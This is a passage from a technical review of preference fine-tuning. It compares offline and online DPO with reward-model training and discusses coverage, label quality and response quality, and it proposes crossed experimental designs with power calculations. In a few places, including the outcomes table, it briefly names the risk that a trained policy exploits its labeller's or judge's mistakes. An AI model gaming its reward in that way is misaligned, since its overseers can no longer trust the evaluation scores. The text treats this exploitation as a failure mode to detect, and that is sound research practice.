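Let $W$ stand for what people prefer, $D$ for the labelled pairs, and $S$ for the new pairs with the reward model's labels. Given the starting model, which both arms share, $S$ depends on $W$ only through $D$. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The summarisation dataset in this study has 92,900 training pairs. Each label carries at most one bit, so the labels carry at most 92,900 bits about people's preferences. A reward model could label a billion new samples without raising that figure.

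Swamy and colleagues add that sampling isn't necessary in principle, because anyone with a reward model and unlimited computing power could calculate the best policy for it directly by summing over all possible responses.

The inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data, but real learners fall short of that limit. The prime factors of a large number add no information to the number, but they are much more useful to know. Samples that add no information could similarly help a real optimiser.

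### When the two methods have the same solution

DPO without a reference policy treats $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and chooses the policy in a class $\Pi$ that makes the recorded labels most probable. Reward modelling maximises the same likelihood over a set of reward functions. If that set contains exactly the functions $\log \pi$ for policies in $\Pi$, the two methods solve the same optimisation problem, and any best reward function $\hat r$ equals $\log \hat\pi$ for some best policy $\hat\pi$.

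RLHF then trains a policy on $\hat r$. With an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$ in place of the KL penalty, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

This reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so the second stage returns the policy that offline training would have found in one step. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO and RLHF with a reference policy, assuming also that $\Pi$ contains the best policies for both versions of the offline loss.

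The theorem holds for any dataset, however poor its coverage, but it shows only that the two methods have the same *set* of solutions. When the pairs allow many solutions, as in the example where policies $P$ and $Q$ had equal DPO loss, two training runs may reach different ones. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation and matching reward and policy classes, whereas Shi and colleagues study unequal classes.

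### The matched comparison

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the equivalence holds in practice, using TL;DR summaries and Pythia models. They trained an SFT model and used it as the starting point for both offline DPO and a reward model. The reward model was the same size, with one extra layer to produce a score, and both learned from the same human-labelled pairs.

For the online arm, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. They then ran DPO on these pairs with the same learning rate, batch size, $\beta$ and number of steps as in the offline arm. They call this online DPO, although they sampled only once, before training.

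The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to ones written by people, averaged over three training seeds.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B (%) | Pythia 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

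When both started from the SFT model and trained for the same number of steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points on the smaller model and 5.9 on the larger one. On the smaller model, an online round after offline DPO beat a second offline epoch by 7.1 points. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), Swamy and colleagues checked that this extra round was not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. The round also improved a score that combines the likelihood of the preference data with the KL penalty and uses no AI judge.

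Swamy and colleagues say that only the training data changed, but their appendix lists two other differences. Online runs that start from the offline DPO model also use it as the reference policy, which relaxes the KL penalty. That makes the 7.1-point gain less informative than the gains from the SFT model, where the reference policy stayed the same. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model strongly favour its most likely tokens, so they multiplied the logits by ten in the online DPO loss. A given change in the network's outputs can then change the loss more, even though $\beta$ is the same.

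Picking the best of 25 samples also improves the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could explain some of the gain.

### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues first consider the view, which they attribute to Tang and colleagues, that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. They respond with the data-processing argument, not a separate experiment. The argument rules out new information about preferences, but the samples could still affect training in other ways. Shenfeld (2026), in *RL's Razor*, compares on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Many policies can solve a new task, and the paper finds that the on-policy method tends to reach those closest in KL to the starting model. On-policy preference pairs might likewise influence which solution a run reaches without adding information.

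The second explanation, from Song and colleagues' coverage theorem, is that offline methods fail to keep the policy near its reference. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but note that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, and that methods with no reference policy can also do well. They also point out that both of their experimental arms use the same regulariser. This last point is weak because DPO regularises the policy only through the responses in the pairs, so different pairs constrain the policy on different responses.

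Online training may be an easier optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues doubt this because online and offline training minimise the same loss, but the same loss can be much easier to minimise on some pairs than on others. They also tested a more careful version, in which redundant samples reduce the computation needed to find a solution, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. They nearly tripled the online data by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% on the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% on the larger. However, the first batch of online data could already have provided most of the computational benefit.

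A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The 2025 version gives the example of a maze, where a reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. To test this on summaries, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from pairs of the SFT model's own samples, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, and a subsequent online round reached 65.2%. The online round therefore still helped when the preference data came from a single policy.

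The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward by best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. At large $N$, the ordinary reward model picked better summaries than DPO's implicit reward did, from both the SFT model and the offline DPO model. It also gave held-out labels a higher likelihood (for the 1.4B models, 0.593 against 0.526).

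The likelihoods are hard to compare because DPO multiplies its log-ratios by $\beta = 0.05$. A log-ratio gap of 2 in the right direction yields a likelihood of only 0.525, so a DPO model can rank pairs well and still score close to 0.5. Best-of-$N$ sampling depends only on the ranking, so it is better evidence. Swamy and colleagues consider this fifth explanation incomplete rather than wrong, because it doesn't explain why two models with the same starting point and data should generalise differently.

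### How a simple judge narrows the search

Their preferred explanation starts from the generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose that a response consists of ten tokens, each 0 or 1, and that people like responses with exactly five 1s. A judge only has to count the 1s at the end, but a policy has to plan ahead. To produce all the good responses equally often, it should write another 1 with probability 1/2 if three of the first six tokens are 1s, and with probability 1/4 if four are.

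With $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the correct logit for a next token is the log of the sum of $e^{r(x,y)}$ over every complete response that could follow from that token. DPO fits these logits directly, while a reward model only has to learn $r$.

This doesn't yet explain the result. A larger set of possible functions normally requires more data, but the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, so neither should need more data than the other. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is larger than it needs to be. If so, reward modelling effectively searches a small set of simple rewards, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$. Training a policy on the learned reward then leads to a member of $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}})$, the set of policies that are optimal for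 some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches all of $\Pi$.

If $\Pi$ contains every policy that is optimal for a simple reward, a set written $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}})$, then RLHF provably finds the policies in that set that make the recorded labels most probable. An offline method restricted to the same set would do equally well, but nobody knows how to impose that restriction without training a reward model first.

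Swamy and colleagues argue that summaries are easier to judge than to write, and they support this by varying the size of the reward model in best-of-$N$ sampling. A 1.4B reward model chose among a 6.9B policy's summaries about as well as a 6.9B one did, and a larger reward model didn't help a 1.4B policy. A small judge was therefore sufficient, but the judges could have performed similarly because the number of labels limited them all equally. The experiment also doesn't measure how complicated the best summarisation policy is.

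### Two tasks where the gain disappears

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways with the 1.4B model.

A very short response, such as a two-word summary, requires little planning, so the best policy is hardly more complicated than the reward. GPT-4o wrote and ranked pairs of these summaries. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and an online round then raised it only to 23.2%.

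The reward here is ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a summary's words also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary that the model never sees during training. A perfect judge would have to know the reference for every post, and could then write it out. Offline DPO reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.354, and after an online round it was 0.352. A second offline epoch reached 0.358, so the score could still improve after the first.

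Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. Poor coverage should also do less damage with two-word summaries, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has no access to the references, so it labels new pairs poorly, and poorly labelled pairs wouldn't help under any of these explanations. The offline pairs in that test were also the best and worst of 25 samples from the SFT model, so the online round had less to add. However, the GPT-4o dataset also consisted of the SFT model's samples, and an online round added 8.4 points there.

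Another prediction, still untested, is that the gap should close with unlimited preference data, because offline training should then learn the best policy directly. In the 2025 version, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that fully describing a good summariser would take far more labels than the dataset has.

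### A challenge from implicit reward models

Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because DPO has to learn something as complicated as a generator. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute this type of explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, even if training multiplies the probability of a correct response by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that began with a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly could learn to rank all responses correctly and still answer correctly less than once in 40 million attempts.

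They also trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, which are widely believed to be harder to find than to check. On new graphs, the implicit reward model chose the correct route in 99.3% of pairs, and an ordinary reward model did so in 98.0%. The same implicit model produced no correct cycles when used as a generator.

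Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward for one response may not raise it for a paraphrase, and can even lower it. In tests with six language models, ordinary reward models performed better when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

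This weakens one step in Swamy and colleagues' explanation but still leaves a role for the reward model. If DPO can learn to judge without learning to write, a second stage that turns judgements into better writing could still be useful. Such a gap between judging and writing would also fit Tang and colleagues' finding that accuracy on pairs is a poor predictor of the quality of a policy's responses.

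There is independent evidence that learning to judge can take less data than learning to generate. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models from four families. All eight learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. The gap usually closed with further training, although it persisted throughout in one small model. However, these models learned facts from plain sentences, and choosing between summaries is probably closer to aesthetic judgement than to factual recall. Davidson and colleagues treat the two separately and note that aesthetic gaps are hard to measure objectively.

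### Coverage or the labeller?

Step 4 of the five-step argument attributes the improvement to the coverage of the new responses. But the matched comparison also replaces people's choices with a reward model's labels. These labels may be more consistent than individual human judgements, and the reward model can pick the best of 25 responses, while the dataset offers only two.

If new samples are labeled by a reward model trained only on the old pairs, and training on them improves the policy, this shows that the old pairs and the starting model already contained enough information for a better policy. That is nearly the opposite of the usual conclusion, that the old data covered too little. New samples labeled this way also can't supply preferences that the old data lacks. In the A/B/C example, a person who saw the terrible answer C among the new samples would reject it, but a reward model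 trained on A-B pairs can only estimate C's value from its resemblance to A and B. If that estimate is too high, the new pairs will push the policy further towards C.

But the responses probably matter too. The next table lists Swamy and colleagues' results for the 1.4B model after one round of DPO from the SFT model.

| Responses in the pairs | Labeller | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | People | 49.7 |
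| SFT model's samples | Reward model trained on people's labels | 56.1 |
| SFT model's samples | GPT-4o | 56.8 |
| SFT model's samples | Reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 58.8 |

When the SFT model writes all the responses, replacing GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's adds only two points. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the online run mostly relabels the same kind of samples. But the gap in difficulty between judging summaries and writing them hasn't changed, so their explanation would predict a bigger gain. The small gain suggests that much of the 6.4-point difference in the main comparison came from the source of the responses.

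This evidence is not conclusive. GPT-4o was both labeller and judge in the last two rows, and the evaluation used 600 prompts, so a single run's win rate has a standard error of about two points. The 8.4-point gain from a further online round is better evidence for the reward model, because GPT-4o supplied no additional labels. However, that round also reset the reference policy, and the paper does not report a second offline epoch on GPT-4o's labels for comparison.

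A change of labeller alone also can't easily explain Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs, which used a reward model's labels and still barely improved on ordinary offline training. A direct test would be to relabel the old pairs with the reward model and run offline DPO on them. If that closes most of the gap, the labeller explains the gain. If it closes very little, the new responses are essential.

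All of these policies are small, and almost all the experiments use one summarisation task. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning, but they have not tested this. Larger models may behave differently. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, reports that the gap between offline DPO and online GRPO shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. Because DPO and GRPO use different losses, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

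### New judgements from people or a stronger model

The data-processing argument no longer applies when people or a stronger model label the new samples. Each new label can add information that was absent from the old pairs, including whether people like a response such as C. Coverage becomes a more plausible explanation, but so does having more or better labels. Lanchantin and colleagues cite several earlier methods that collected new pairs in every round and did much better than offline DPO. How strongly those gains support the coverage explanation depends on where the labels came from.

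Guo and colleagues' online runs lost their advantage when the annotator was as small as the policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with a language model as judge. Training a 32-billion-parameter judge on the policy's responses made it about 10% more accurate. The same training hardly improved a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and the policy did no better with that judge than with an untrained one of the same size.

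Swamy and colleagues' reward models were no larger than their policies and still helped, so a stronger labeller isn't always necessary. To measure what new judgements add, a researcher can give the same on-policy samples to two labellers, one that has learned only from the old pairs and one with new knowledge, and train a policy on each set of labels. If the policies perform equally well, the new judgements contributed little.

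## When the model's own samples do not help, and how to read each outcome

On-policy pairs improved the model in most experiments so far, but Swamy and colleagues found almost no gain on two-word summaries. If replacing offline pairs with on-policy ones brings no improvement, it is usually premature to conclude that the model has reached the limit of its capacity, because the result also depends on how good the model's own samples are and on the data they replace.

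### How far the best responses lie from the starting model's

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how often the reference policy produces good responses. In their simplest task, each response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average of ten token rewards. They compared a reward function whose best tokens the reference policy rarely produces with one whose best tokens are close to the ones it produces most often. The policy learned by imitating the best of several samples, and they varied how many samples it used before drawing new ones from the updated policy. With the total number of samples held constant, fresher samples gave better results under both reward functions, but stale samples did much less harm when the best tokens were already common.

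They then used PPO to train language models on three tasks in which the reward depends only on length, with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Every gradient step used 64 responses, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time, so larger generation batches meant staler data.

| Task | Best responses | Preference pairs | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Much shorter than usual | Similar to the reference policy's responses | Better results |
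| Skew Length | Much shorter than usual | 95% cut short, so mostly unlike them | Better results, with a larger gap in the reward model's scores |
| Mode Length | Close to average length | Similar to the reference policy's responses | Almost none |

On-policy DPO showed the same pattern, doing best on the first two tasks and about as well as the other methods on Mode Length. Fresher samples also gave higher rewards with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and simulated human preferences over general instructions. Tajwar and colleagues point out that labellers tend to favour longer responses than people usually write, so the best responses in this setting are probably unusual for the reference policy too.

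They conclude that on-policy sampling is most useful when the best responses are rare under the starting model, and that offline training may be enough when they are common. However, all their tasks with rare good responses also reward partial progress. Suppose that each of ten tokens is correct with probability 0.1. A perfect response then appears once in ten billion samples, but in about 69% of sampled pairs one response has more correct tokens than the other. A labeller who counts correct tokens can therefore guide the policy step by step. If only a perfect response earns reward, almost every pair is a tie and gives the policy nothing to learn from.

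### Two rounds of training in four orders

Most of those comparisons were between fresh and stale samples from one model. But a data swap often replaces another model's responses, which may be better than anything the model being trained can write. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with three models in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, while Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had been through only supervised fine-tuning.

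Each model went through two rounds of DPO. In each round, the pairs were either UltraFeedback responses, which come from other models, or samples from the current policy. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs, including the UltraFeedback ones, and every arm reset the reference policy at the start of each round. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
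|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3 in every comparison. For Phi-2 they were always slightly worse, but the largest difference, 1.8 points, is only about 1.6 standard errors with 805 test prompts.

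The data source that helped Zephyr more changed between rounds. In the first round, off-policy pairs raised its score more than twice as much as its own samples did. After an off-policy round, its own samples added 12.5 points, while more off-policy pairs added only 3.0. On-policy data went from 7.1 points behind to 9.5 ahead, a change of 16.6 points with a standard error of about 3.

Zephyr scored 19.2 after two on-policy rounds and 23.8 after two off-policy rounds, but it reached 33.3 when an off-policy round came before an on-policy one. The network, labeller and loss were the same in all three runs. Someone who ran only the first two would find no gain from on-policy data and might mistakenly blame the model's capacity.

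Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about what the labeller prefers and benefits most from diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it benefits most from high-quality responses. To separate diversity and quality from the effect of being on-policy, they trained Zephyr on pairs generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the first round, these pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own samples (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). After an off-policy round, they added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 for UltraFeedback. Another model's responses therefore provided more than half of the second-round advantage that on-policy pairs had over UltraFeedback.

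The two stages describe these results well, but the evidence for the role of diversity is limited because Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. A dataset can pair clearly different responses without covering a wide range of answers, so UltraFeedback's advantage in the first round could simply come from greater contrast within its pairs.

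They also propose a test for choosing between on-policy and off-policy data. For each prompt, the labeller compares responses from the current model with responses from the off-policy dataset. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the next round should be on-policy. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of DPO training. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Across five models, including a small Qwen model and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, though many of the differences were within the noise. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the model's responses won 58% of comparisons but off-policy pairs still led to more improvement.

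This rule seems to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that on-policy sampling is most useful when the starting model rarely writes good responses. But the two studies compare on-policy sampling with different alternatives. Compared with the model's own older samples, fresh samples help it move towards responses it used to write rarely. But if a dataset of better responses from other models is available, a weak model may do better to learn from that first.

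### Other models' responses can be enough

Experiments by Pan and colleagues also suggest that response quality matters. They varied the chosen and rejected responses in the UltraFeedback pairs separately. When the rejected responses were always the worst ones, improving the chosen responses from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen responses were always the best ones, changing the quality of the rejected responses moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. Switching to the model's own samples can therefore fail because it replaces good chosen responses with mediocre ones.

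On-policy rejected responses didn't make up for poor chosen ones, and raising the on-policy share of the data from 10% to 20% brought no further gain.

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

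If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the result is exactly $\pi_w$, so the model can do no better than the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable in general to expect a model to do much better than its chosen responses, but their formula allows this in other cases. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer 30% of the time, while the chosen responses are excellent 20% of the time and the rejected ones 10%. Imitating the chosen responses would lower the model's rate to 20%. DPO raises it to 49% with $\beta = 1$ and to 68% with $\beta = 0.5$, because excellent answers are twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones.

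Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) observed this in language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In a toy test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response, more than either. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1.

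Geng and colleagues started their main experiment from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. The chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Geng and colleagues counted the larger model's response as better without using a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Relabelling the small models' responses with GPT-4o also made little difference, giving 62.9.

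They prove a similar result for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose accuracy depends on the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of that angle for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for a better and a worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's can improve it if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s,$$

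where $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With many dimensions, $s$ is usually near zero, so the condition can hold even when both teachers are less accurate than the student. Training must also stop in time, before the student learns too many of the teachers' errors.

A quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses isn't always enough to improve a model. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that performance rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the Tülu model on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse, and both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop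 does more harm when both responses are much better than what the model can write, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

They also report that the quality of the chosen responses stops mattering much once it reaches the starting model's level, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. The different benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the chosen responses while keeping a large, constant gap between them and the rejected ones added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on a school mathematics test, so an average over 11 benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge or reasoning, would show a smaller effect.

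If the old data consists of pairs like these, switching to the model's own samples might help little because the old pairs already work well. Geng and colleagues did not train the Tülu model on pairs of its own responses, so their results don't show whether doing so would have worked even better.

### Safety tuning with own and borrowed responses

In safety tuning, other models' responses can work badly. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts, varying the source of the response pairs. In one arm, the model being trained wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. Other arms either paired a chosen response from GPT-4o or a larger model with a rejected one from the model being trained, or had the reward model pick the best and worst responses from a pool of up to 11 models.

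On safety prompts, the self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate in every model family. The pools came next, and the arms that always chose the stronger model's response did worst. The comparison with the pools is the most informative because the same reward model ranked the responses in both. The ranking is less certain than its consistency suggests, since each attack rate comes from only 100 responses and has a standard error of up to 5 points.

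Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the model did not become safer. A linear classifier could also easily tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The policy could therefore lower its loss by learning GPT-4o's style instead of which answers are safe. Style distinguishes the responses less when both come from similar models, which may be why pairs from sibling Qwen models worked so well.

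These results point in the opposite direction from those of Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, in which self-generated pairs made chat models less safe. The starting models may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most requests, so most pairs compared two refusals. Wang and colleagues' models may have given a wider mix of safe and unsafe answers, and picking the best and worst of several samples makes a pair more likely to contain one of each.

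Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the sources on general benchmarks. The Llama 3.1 model's average accuracy was between 56% and 58% with every kind of pair, including those from the original dataset. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, which preference tuning may hardly change. A researcher who relied on them alone would have missed the large differences in safety.

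### Why no gain says little about capacity

If training on new preference pairs improves the model, the policy class can perform at least that well. Neither a gain nor the lack of one can establish a capacity limit, because that would require an upper bound on what the policy class can do.

One alternative explanation is that the model almost never samples a good response. Suppose it solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts. Sampling eight responses to each of 10,000 problems would then yield about eight correct solutions among 80,000 responses, and nearly every preference pair would compare two wrong ones. The network might still be able to represent a policy that solves most of the problems. Adding correct solutions from another source, or sampling much more often on a few problems, can test this explanation.

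The labeller may also be unable to rank the samples. With enough data, DPO's target for the implicit reward gap between the better and the worse response is $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the probability that the labeller picks the better one. The target is 2.20 when $q$ is 90% but only 0.20 when $q$ is 55%, and at 55% a limited number of labels may not show which response the labeller tends to prefer. Checking a few hundred labels against people's choices, or against a program's results if a program can verify the answers, costs much less than another training run.

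The old pairs may already have supplied everything DPO could use. If the model still behaves badly, the fault could lie in the loss, the optimiser or the policy class. One check is to train on half of the old pairs. If the result hardly changes, the number of pairs is probably not the limit, although they may all omit the same kind of response.

A better way to test for a capacity limit is to train the model directly on examples of the wanted behaviour. If a well-tuned run can't reproduce that behaviour even on its training prompts, but a run with more trainable parameters can, the first run probably had too few trainable parameters.

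### Outcomes and the next test

The table lists the main explanations that remain after each outcome of a data swap, with a test for each.

| Outcome | Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | The old pairs omitted important responses | Train on the new pairs in random order |
| Gain | The new labels are better | Relabel the old pairs with the new labeller |
| Gain | The new chosen responses are better | Match the chosen responses' scores in both arms |
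| Gain | The loss or optimiser works badly on the old pairs | Tune both on the old pairs |
| Gain | The policy class is too small, and the new mix of pairs hides it | Add trainable parameters in both arms |
| No gain | The model never samples a good response | Add good responses from elsewhere |
| No gain | The labeller cannot rank the samples | Check its labels against people or a program |
| No gain | The old pairs were already sufficient | Train on half of them |
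| No gain | The policy class is too small | Imitate good responses with fewer and more trainable parameters |
| No gain | The evaluation is noisy or insensitive | Use more prompts and a test of the specific failure |
| Loss | The model's responses are worse than the old ones | Have the labeller compare old responses with new ones |
| Loss | The responses within each new pair are too similar | Remove the most similar pairs and track the probability of the chosen responses |
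| Loss | The policy exploits the labeller's mistakes | Evaluate with a separate judge at several points in training |

Several of these causes can be present at once. For example, a gain from relabelling the old pairs doesn't rule out a contribution from the new responses.

### A crossed design

The three-response example showed why a single data swap can't separate the effects of data and capacity. A crossed design varies both by training a restricted and an unrestricted version of the model on each kind of data. The two versions should share a starting model and differ only in how many parameters training can change. Their first on-policy samples then come from the same distribution, unlike those of two different networks. Freezing parameters can make optimisation harder, so each version needs its own hyperparameter tuning on each dataset.

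Two controls help to explain any effect of the data. One relabels the old pairs with the new labeller, and the other trains on the new pairs in random order, as Tang and colleagues did. Together with the original old and new pairs, these make four kinds of data, each tested at two levels of capacity. All eight cells should use the same prompts, loss, reference policy and number of training steps, and should be scored by a judge that played no part in labelling. The invented win rates below show how to read the results.

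| Data | Restricted model (%) | Unrestricted model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, old labels | 40 | 46 |
| Old pairs, new labels | 44 | 50 |
| New pairs, shuffled | 45 | 55 |
| New pairs, in order | 50 | 57 |

Each step down the table changes one thing. In the restricted model, the new labels add 4 points, the new responses 1 and their order 5. In the unrestricted model, the same steps add 4, 5 and 2. The full data swap adds about the same in both models (10 and 11 points). However, the restricted model gains little from the new responses unless they arrive in order, while the unrestricted model can use most of them in any order.

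Moving from relabelled old pairs to shuffled new ones still changes both coverage and quality, unless the researcher matches the scores of the chosen responses. Each version's shuffled pairs should come from its own online run, because the two policies begin to write different responses during training.

The difference between the two models' gains is called the interaction. For the full swap in the table it is

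$$(57 - 46) - (50 - 40) = 1 \text{ point}.$$

A large positive interaction would mean that the new data help more when the model has more capacity. Researchers should choose the measure before running the experiment, because the sign of the interaction can depend on the measure, as it did in the three-response example.

### How many comparisons the design needs

A win rate near 50% from $n$ independent comparisons has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. With 1,000 comparisons per cell, the standard error of each cell's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points.

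| Quantity | Number of cells | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One win rate | 1 | 1.6 |
| Difference between two win rates | 2 | 2.2 |
| Interaction | 4 | 3.2 |

In the invented results, the new responses added 1 point in the restricted model and 5 in the unrestricted one. That 4-point difference was the main evidence that the two models use the new pairs differently, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors. The experiment would need about 4,900 comparisons per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 4 points at the 5% significance level.

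Using the same prompts in every cell can reduce the standard error of the interaction, because some prompts are easier to win on whichever model answers. If results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between cells, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.2 points.

Variation between training runs adds error that more test prompts can't reduce. If win rates vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the interaction rises from 3.2 to 5.1 points with one run per cell. With three runs per cell, and the 1,000 comparisons divided among them, it is 3.9 points. Even without this variation, an estimated interaction of zero from 1,000 independent comparisons per cell is compatible with a true interaction of about 6 points in either direction, so it is poor evidence that capacity makes no difference.
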